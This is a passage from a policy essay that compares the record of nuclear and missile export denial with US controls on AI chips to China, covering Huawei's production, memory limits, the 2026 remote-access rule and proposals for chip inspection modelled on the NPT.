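Only ten countries have acquired the bomb, so it is hard to rule out chance as the reason for the slowdown. If the ten dates had been spread at random over the seventy years, seven or more would have fallen in the first thirty about 8% of the time. Leaving out the United States, which had no foreign supplier to restrain it, raises the figure to about 13%. But the number of countries able to build a bomb was growing, which makes the slowdown more impressive. She supports the counts with detailed studies of India, South Korea and Romania.

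More seriously, she counts sales of complete facilities but not components. Pakistan built its enrichment plant largely from components in the same years when, by her figures, the market was closing. She calls the NSG "highly effective" from 1975, but Jayita Sarkar, another contributor to Saunders and colleagues, says scholars agree that the United States found nuclear trade extremely hard to control in the 1970s and 1980s. Both can be right if supplier states mostly stopped selling whole plants but their companies kept selling parts.

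Gheorghe's periods also fit Pakistan poorly. She treats 1975 to 1990 as a time of milder rivalry, yet the Soviet war in Afghanistan led the United States to waive its sanctions on Pakistan. She expects more proliferation now that several great powers are competing again. No new nuclear state has appeared since her data end in 2014, but only twelve years have passed, and recent programmes have taken about 17.

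### Selling the option

Some governments stop short of a bomb because the ability to build one is already useful. Volpe (2015) argues in *Proliferation Persuasion* that states able to make bomb material often wait for long periods or never build a weapon because they can bargain with this ability, known as nuclear latency. In his account, they can offer restraint in exchange for aid, security promises or the lifting of sanctions.

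Under the decision rule, a state gains V − C − P − B by building, so another government has to offer it at least that much to stop. In the earlier example, the state that had learned to produce at home would have gained 100 − 90 = 10, so any offer worth more than 10 would have been enough. Such a deal could be much better for both sides than sanctions or war.

In later work Volpe argues that such bargaining works best at an intermediate level of capability. If a country has only a few laboratories, nobody believes it could soon have a bomb. If it has large plants and a stockpile, other governments doubt that it will stop once they have made concessions. The Agreed Framework with North Korea and the 2015 deal with Iran both involved countries between these extremes.

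Volpe relies on case studies, which suit the subject because governments seldom announce that they are threatening to build a bomb. But that secrecy also makes his argument hard to test, because a country with an enrichment plant and no weapon may be bargaining, keeping its options open, or making reactor fuel. There is also no reliable count of failed attempts at bargaining, so Volpe can explain how it succeeds but not how often.

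### Five countries that stopped

China's 1964 test alarmed several of its neighbours, but only India responded by building an arsenal. Miller attributes this largely to American efforts to stop the others. The table compares two of those neighbours, Japan and Taiwan, with South Korea, Brazil and Argentina. The entries are judgements based on the countries' histories, and none of the statistical studies uses this scale.

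| Country | Could it make bomb material? | Alliance protection | Threatened abandonment | Domestic change | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Very important | Minor | Minor | Reassured others |
| South Korea | No, when it first stopped | Important but in doubt | Very important | Important after 1979 | Secondary |
| Taiwan | Only on a small scale | Weakened after 1979 | Very important | Minor | Helped, but missed some work |
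| Brazil and Argentina | Yes, on a small scale | Minor | Minor | Very important | Confirmed the decision |

Japan is the clearest case of a state that has not built weapons even though suppliers did not deny it the technology. It has its own enrichment plant, and foreign suppliers helped it acquire reprocessing technology. Its power companies own enough plutonium for thousands of bombs. French and British plants separated most of this plutonium under contract, and most of it is still stored in those two countries. In January 1965, three months after China's test, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked President Johnson for assurances of American protection and received them. Secret studies for the Japanese government later in the decade concluded that the country could make a bomb but would alarm its neighbours and gain little security. Montgomery lists Japan with Sweden, Switzerland, Australia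 and West Germany as countries that explored nuclear weapons but lacked a clear motive to continue.

South Korea wanted the bomb more. Its president, Park Chung Hee, stepped up work on it after the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that he was putting the whole relationship at risk, and in early 1976 he cancelled the purchase. Denial and pressure worked together because Park didn't yet have a plant of his own. Doubts about American protection had encouraged the programme, but the fear of losing that protection helped to stop the French deal. Park was still interested in nuclear weapons when his intelligence chief shot him in 1979. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power in a coup that December, needed American support for his new military government and ended the remaining work.

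Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same general type as India's CIRUS. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing, but some of its scientists resumed secret work in the 1980s. The United States learned of this from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who was working for the CIA and left Taiwan in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor. Julia Macdonald, writing in Saunders and colleagues, suggests that Taiwan may have believed the earlier threats but carried on because it feared the Americans would abandon it anyway, or because it expected to keep the work hidden. The fear of abandonment was reasonable, since the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980.

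Brazil and Argentina depended much less on American protection. Both learned to enrich uranium at home, which Argentina announced in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Neither faced an enemy that gave it a pressing need for a bomb, and Montgomery describes their pursuit of one as limited. As civilians replaced military rulers, the two governments began showing each other their secret plants. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites.

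Inspectors made the change of mind easier to sustain. Each government could stop without wondering whether the other had, and a later president who wanted to restart the work would have had to expel the neighbour's inspectors first. But inspectors can't have caused the original change, because the presidents were already visiting each other's plants in 1987.

### Denial or lack of demand

Miller's two conditions are a fairly good fit for the four states that defeated denial. India tested before Congress passed most of its sanctions laws. Pakistan depended on American aid, but the United States had shown that it would waive the penalties. North Korea and, after 1979, Iran had little American trade or aid to lose. But Miller used Pakistan and Iran as case studies, so those two can't serve as an independent test of his theory.

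Gheorghe's explanation fits these four less well. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all built enrichment plants after the market for complete plants had largely closed. Kemp's findings on small centrifuge teams also fit her explanation less well. It fits South Korea better, which was trying to buy a whole reprocessing plant and gave up when it couldn't.

Of the roughly thirty countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants, about twenty never built a weapon. Denial of technology is a poor explanation for why they didn't take the last step, especially for Japan, which has far more plutonium than it would need. Their governments either did not want a bomb enough or feared the consequences of building one. This comparison only roughly separates the effect of denial from that of weak demand, because many of the plants were tiny and export controls may have helped to keep them that way.

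Lack of demand therefore probably explains more of the restraint than denial does, at least among industrial countries. Petrovics's results support this view, and so do the missile programmes that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abandoned. Denial seems to have mattered most where a government was undecided or open to pressure and still needed foreign equipment. In those cases it gave other governments time to make threats or offers, and the country time to change leaders.

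But demand depends partly on supply. A government that expects a bomb to take 17 years and knows it may lose its main ally is unlikely to start a programme, so it will appear in data sets as uninterested. No existing study can reliably distinguish it from a government that would have refused a bomb even if the equipment had been for sale.

Most statistical work assumes that the same influences operated in 1945 as in 2010. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow doubts this, because technology has become easier to obtain and the treaty did not exist in 1945. To test the assumption, he builds models on data from one period and checks how well they predict behaviour in others.

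American protection is one influence that could change. Macdonald warns that if the United States pulled back from its alliances, it would lose leverage over its allies just as they gained a stronger reason to want the bomb. Export controls would remain, but they would constrain Japan less than South Korea, because Japan already has the material and an enrichment plant. South Korea has a large nuclear industry but no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant, so it would have to buy or build one.

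## What the nuclear and missile record says about AI chips

Suppliers' refusal to sell constrained South Korea in the 1970s because it still had to buy a reprocessing plant. China is partly in that position with AI chips in late 2026. It designs and makes chips that can run large models, so the American controls no longer keep it from having AI chips. But its chips are much slower than Nvidia's and it makes far fewer, largely because foreign governments block it from buying the best lithography machines and memory.

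### What China can make

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million AI chips. The gap in compute is much larger. Measured in equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, and no more than 6% anywhere in Epoch's range. On Epoch's assumptions, Huawei makes roughly 80% of China's domestically produced AI compute, so adding the other Chinese makers would bring China's total to about 5% of Nvidia's.

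The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, reaches a similar result by a different method. It assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, figures it calls very aggressive, and still puts Huawei's computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second.

Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never licensed a sale to China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relies on, uses older machines and exposes the finest layers several times, which is slow and ruins more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese company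 that makes Nvidia's. Epoch expects SMIC to stay at its current class of process until at least the end of the decade, and TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. A fast AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch's estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for this year's chips shows how much the company depends on foreign supply.

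| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are very uncertain, as Epoch acknowledges. But if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable.

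China has more room to expand processor production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and a large increase in Ascend production would need at most 20,000 of them. China therefore resembles a country that can make 95% of a missile but has to buy the rest from a few companies whose governments won't let them sell it.

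Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for some kinds of work. When a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. Epoch estimates that Huawei's best 2026 chip may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, assuming the Huawei chip costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000.

### Why market shares mislead

Chinese companies have taken over much of their home market, and some commentators treat this as proof that the controls have failed. Estimates of the companies' share differ widely. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) cites the market research firm IDC, which estimates that Nvidia still had 34% of the chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%. The investment research firm Bernstein gives Nvidia 8% and Huawei about half, according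 to 莊, in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports that another firm, TrendForce, expects Chinese makers to take nearly 90% of the high-end market this year, up from the roughly 50% it predicted in December 2025.

Some of the disagreement comes from what each firm counts. Bernstein's 8% covers Nvidia's legal sales, measured in dollars. IDC counts chips and doesn't say whether it includes smuggled ones. None of these figures shows how much compute China has, because a country that could import nothing would supply 100% of its own market however few chips it made.

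Bernstein's forecast of self-sufficiency is more relevant. Bernstein expects Chinese chips to meet 39% of the country's demand in 2026 and more than all of it by 2028, with domestic sales growing by 74% a year. At that rate, sales would roughly triple in two years, so the forecast requires demand to grow by less than a fifth over the same period. That seems low for a country whose AI companies complain of a shortage, and high prices may already be holding measured demand down. Huawei recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

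### Training on Huawei chips

Running a finished model is easier than training one, which takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs well on Huawei's hardware, and the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to operate its models. As of September, leading Chinese laboratories still did most of their training on Nvidia chips.

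That may be changing. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported in November, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If V5 is competitive and DeepSeek trained it mainly on those chips, denying China foreign chips will no longer keep it from training one frontier model. China's ability to train many such models and serve them to hundreds of millions of users would still depend on how many chips it has.

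### Renting what China can't buy

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting foreign chips in overseas data centres and using smuggled ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented compute accounts for nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips for another fifth. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites a Chinese estimate of roughly 30% for the rented share. If these figures are about right, nearly half of China's AI compute came through gaps in the controls.

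In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close the largest gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shoppers and social media users see. Because smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule also requires licences for chips going to those countries, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

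National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A company can fine-tune models or run a modest service with that many chips, but it can't train a frontier model.

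The restriction also applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that bought them for other customers needs American permission before it starts selling that much compute to a Chinese company. Nuclear suppliers have long attached similar conditions to reactors and fuel, but they could rely on IAEA inspectors to check compliance. For chips, the exporters and data centres have to investigate their own customers and keep the records.

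The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so its full effect won't be visible until well into 2027. Early signs suggest a real squeeze. Tencent's president said that it "sets everyone back in China", and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chinese models had been about six months behind American ones, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says they may now fall up to nine months behind. Chinese companies are already exploring ways to use data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. One consultant thinks middlemen may also be able to lease compute in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

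American policy has been less consistent than this rule suggests. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). China then effectively blocked the imports to make its companies buy domestic chips. Some of the shortage is therefore Beijing's choice, though the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip.

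Denial still limits China in advanced lithography, high-bandwidth memory and total compute. It no longer prevents China from making a usable AI chip, and V5 may soon show whether it limits China's ability to train a frontier model.

### How long an output gap lasts

In 2026 Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's. Suppose Nvidia's grows by a factor of a each year and Huawei's by a factor of b. After t years the gap is

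26 × (a/b)^t

and if b is larger than a, Huawei catches up after ln 26 / ln(b/a) years. The growth rates below are assumptions. Epoch's projections have Nvidia's output slightly more than doubling each year to 2028.

| Nvidia's yearly growth | Huawei's yearly growth | Gap after 4 years | Huawei reaches a quarter of Nvidia's output | Huawei catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | ×1.5 | 82 times | Never | Never |
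| ×2 | ×2 | 26 times | Never | Never |
| ×2 | ×3 | 5 times | 4.6 years | 8.0 years |
| ×1.2 | ×2 | 3.4 times | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |
| ×2 | ×4 | 1.6 times | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |

Huawei would close the gap quickly only if it grew much faster than Nvidia for years. Tripling every year for eight years would multiply its output more than 6,000 times, so the longer times in the table show only that the gap wouldn't close soon. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch projects a gap of about 100 times in 2028, which is worse for Huawei than the first row. In Epoch's most optimistic case, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. If Nvidia kept doubling its output every year from nearly 100 million in 2028, Huawei would make 3% to 4.5% as much as Nvidia in 2030, about the same share as now.

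In the row where both companies double their output each year, Huawei reaches Nvidia's 2026 output after 4.7 years and always stays that far behind. If what matters is having more compute than a rival, denial keeps working indefinitely. But if some dangerous capability takes a fixed amount of compute, denial delays it by less than five years. Better software would shorten that delay. If it halved the compute needed for a given result each year, then after about 2.4 years Huawei's customers could do what Nvidia's can do today.

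These figures compare only two companies' yearly output. China also has its older Nvidia chips and whatever it rents or smuggles. Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States, and Google and others make their own AI chips. The assumption about software matters most, because chip controls do little to stop researchers from finding more efficient methods.

### Where the comparison with bombs breaks down

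AI has no clear equivalent of the first bomb. A company with ten times as much compute can try more experiments, train larger models and run more copies of them. The decision rule for nuclear weapons is about whether a state will build them, while the question for compute is how much a state will buy or make. Denial makes each additional unit more expensive. Smugglers in China reportedly ask about $1 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, far above the normal price. Buyers who pay that get some compute, but much less than the same money would buy elsewhere.

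This difference makes chip controls look more durable than nuclear ones. A country denied enriched uranium can eventually make what it needs in a small hidden centrifuge plant, whereas a few thousand smuggled chips do little to close a gap of millions.

AI chips lose their value within several years as better ones appear, which also helps the suppliers. Bomb material and basic centrifuges stay useful for decades. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so anyone still using old chips pays far more for electricity to do the same work. A buyer can't rely on stocking up once, as Huawei is finding with its HBM. The suppliers' advantage lasts only while the leading companies keep improving their chips. If progress slowed, Chinese chips would become good enough, much as the basic centrifuge did.

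Lithography machines age more slowly than AI chips. The ones China bought before the controls can keep printing chips for years, though they need spare parts and servicing. They are the closest equivalent to the machine tools that made Iraq's and Pakistan's centrifuge parts.

Civilian demand makes controls harder to maintain. By the Nuclear Suppliers Group's tests, AI chips are excellent candidates for control because so few companies can make them, but close to hopeless because the same chips are used to recommend videos, translate documents and design drugs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has complained that the controls handed a $50 billion market to Huawei, and no exporter of maraging steel ever had that much money at stake. The US government is trying to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones by exempting recommender systems, although both kinds of use rely on the same chips.

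China is also much larger than any of the four countries that defeated nuclear denial. Pakistan had to buy nearly everything abroad, whereas China has its own chip designers, factories and packaging companies, and enough domestic customers to support several competing chipmakers. It can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of the rare earth metals that foreign manufacturers need.

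China's size lets it look for routes that the controls don't cover. Huawei plans to get around its lack of EUV by stacking layers of processor circuits, starting with phones in 2026 and reaching its AI chips in 2030. Epoch notes that suppliers can still sell China most of the tools for bonding those layers. Besi, a leading maker of one such tool, got about 27% of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the last quarter. Iraq did the same kind of buying, and the 1992 Dual-Use List came only in response. Epoch thinks Huawei will still be behind in 2030, since Nvidia expects to stack much denser circuits two years earlier.

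No treaty forbids China from building AI chips or training powerful models. As with missiles, China breaks no promise by succeeding, so the United States can't ask third countries to help enforce a promise. No international inspectors count chips, either. The IAEA could measure Iran's enriched uranium until the bombing began, while analysts can't agree whether Nvidia has 8% or 34% of the Chinese market.

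Controls on AI chips face two further problems that have no nuclear parallel. Companies can rent access to chips over the internet. And a trained model is a file that people can copy, so a company without enough chips to train a frontier model may still obtain one. Chinese laboratories have used distillation, in which they train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. American companies are now trying to prevent this, and one Shanghai investor told AFP that their efforts and the US chip restrictions together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

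### CoCom and the argument over chip controls

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc is in some ways a closer precedent for AI chip controls than the nuclear cases, because its main target was also a large industrial and military power. The United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) from 1949 to 1994. Like the MTCR, it had no treaty and worked by consensus. Its members disagreed about how strict to be, and Britain abandoned the tighter rules for trade with China in 1957. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers.

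Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College who have studied CoCom, argue that controls like it weaken over time and push the target to find substitutes. There is good evidence of substitution in China. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model. Each company that rewrites its software for Huawei's Ascend chips also becomes a little less likely to return to American chips if the controls end.

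The Soviet experience is less helpful to their argument. The Soviet Union copied IBM's computers from the late 1960s and never caught up in microelectronics. CoCom was not the only cause, since Soviet factories also had poor incentives and no competition. China's companies compete fiercely at home and sell abroad, so China should do better at making substitutes than the Soviet Union did. Its government had also made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2015, well before the American controls, so the controls did not start the effort, though they have probably sped it up by guaranteeing customers for Huawei.

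The historian Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, emphasizes the lead that the controls have created. The production estimates mostly support him. Without controls, SMIC would have EUV machines, and Huawei could order from TSMC and buy Korean memory. Huawei was so short of good processors in 2024 that, according to Epoch, it used a shell company to get about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers. The lead in AI models is only months, far smaller than the lead in chips, and its value depends on what American companies and the government do with it.

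Miller's view and Lind and Mastanduno's can both be right. A control can widen the gap now while giving the target a stronger reason to close it later, and the table of growth rates shows why that incentive may take a long time to matter. They disagree over how fast China would have progressed if it could have kept buying chips. Cheap Nvidia chips might have kept Huawei small, but they would also have given Chinese laboratories much more compute from 2022 onwards, and it is hard to see how that would have left them further behind.

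Chatham House, the London think tank, has argued that chips are a poor bargaining tool. The H200 episode supports this, since the United States offered to sell the chips and Beijing preferred that its companies do without them. A supplier can't trade access for concessions if the other government sees dependence as the danger. Washington's repeated policy reversals make this worse, because Chinese officials have to assume that it may withdraw any access it grants. Pakistan drew a similar conclusion about American aid.

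The case against bargaining is weaker for the newest restrictions. Chinese companies clearly want to rent Nvidia's best chips, and their government had tolerated the rentals. The supplier can also cut off a customer who rents, which gives renting more bargaining value than a sale but also makes Beijing unlikely to promise much for it.

### Proposals that borrow from the NPT

Several writers want to add inspection or a bargain to plain denial. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leading OpenAI, suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA to inspect and audit AI projects above a threshold of capability or compute. This could work even if China stopped buying American chips, since governments could agree to inspection for their own safety. But nuclear safeguards spread partly because suppliers made them a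 condition of sale, and a country that makes its own chips would face no such condition.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspection might work. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, owners would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check those records against the snapshots on a sample of chips. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Tracking depends on the number of factories being small, but they could be in any country. The system could still work if China made all its own chips, provided that China let inspectors into SMIC, Huawei built the snapshot feature into its chips, and American officials had some way to trust that feature.

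Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civil nuclear technology. Under the proposal, member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and keep non-members from undermining the arrangement. Members would join partly for access to chips and AI that they can't get elsewhere, so the proposal relies heavily on their continued dependence. That assumption is reasonable for Brazil or Thailand but a poor one for China, and it would become less reasonable for the others if Huawei began exporting large numbers of chips.

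*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments guard advanced chips much as they guard fissile material, mainly to keep AI weapons away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This aim depends least on China needing foreign chips, because a terrorist group will not build its own chip factory, whoever supplies the rest of the world. But it requires China and the United States to track chips with similar care, which China would do only if it saw the same danger.

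None of these proposals has an obvious substitute for the NPT's central promise, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons while keeping civil nuclear power. Valuable civilian AI systems and the worrying ones run on the same chips, and may be the same model, so a government would find it much harder to give up one and keep the other.

### What the earlier cases would predict

The predictions in this table are inferences from the nuclear and missile record. None is a finding about chips, and each could prove wrong.

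| Earlier experience | Inferred prediction for chips | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small teams learned to build basic centrifuges | China will make adequate AI chips without EUV, while the best stay out of reach for longer | SMIC's yields fail to improve by 2030 |
| A uranium shortage limited India's options after it had the bomb | Memory will limit China's compute for years after its chips work well | CXMT meets Huawei's needs by 2028 |
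| Pakistan bought through cover companies, then became a seller | Smuggling will continue, and Huawei's exports will give other countries a way round American conditions | Huawei sells few AI chips abroad |
| North Korea bought fewer parts abroad, and outsiders lost track of its output | Estimates of Chinese production will become less reliable as foreign parts disappear | Independent estimates converge |
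| Iran kept to counted limits until the United States left the deal | A cap on compute would need inspectors and benefits that last | Rivals observe a cap that nobody verifies |
| Threats of sanctions worked best on dependent countries | Malaysia and Singapore will comply more than China does | Large unlicensed clusters appear there |
| The United States loosened missile rules for friends and customers | Washington will keep making exceptions for sales | The controls outlast several administrations unchanged |

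The centrifuge prediction may apply least well to AI chips, because the requirements for a bomb stayed the same while the demands on chips keep rising. The prediction about Huawei's exports is still mostly untested. The company is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but it can't yet meet demand at home.

The claim about dependent countries has some early support. Days before the November rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). After the rule appeared, at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.
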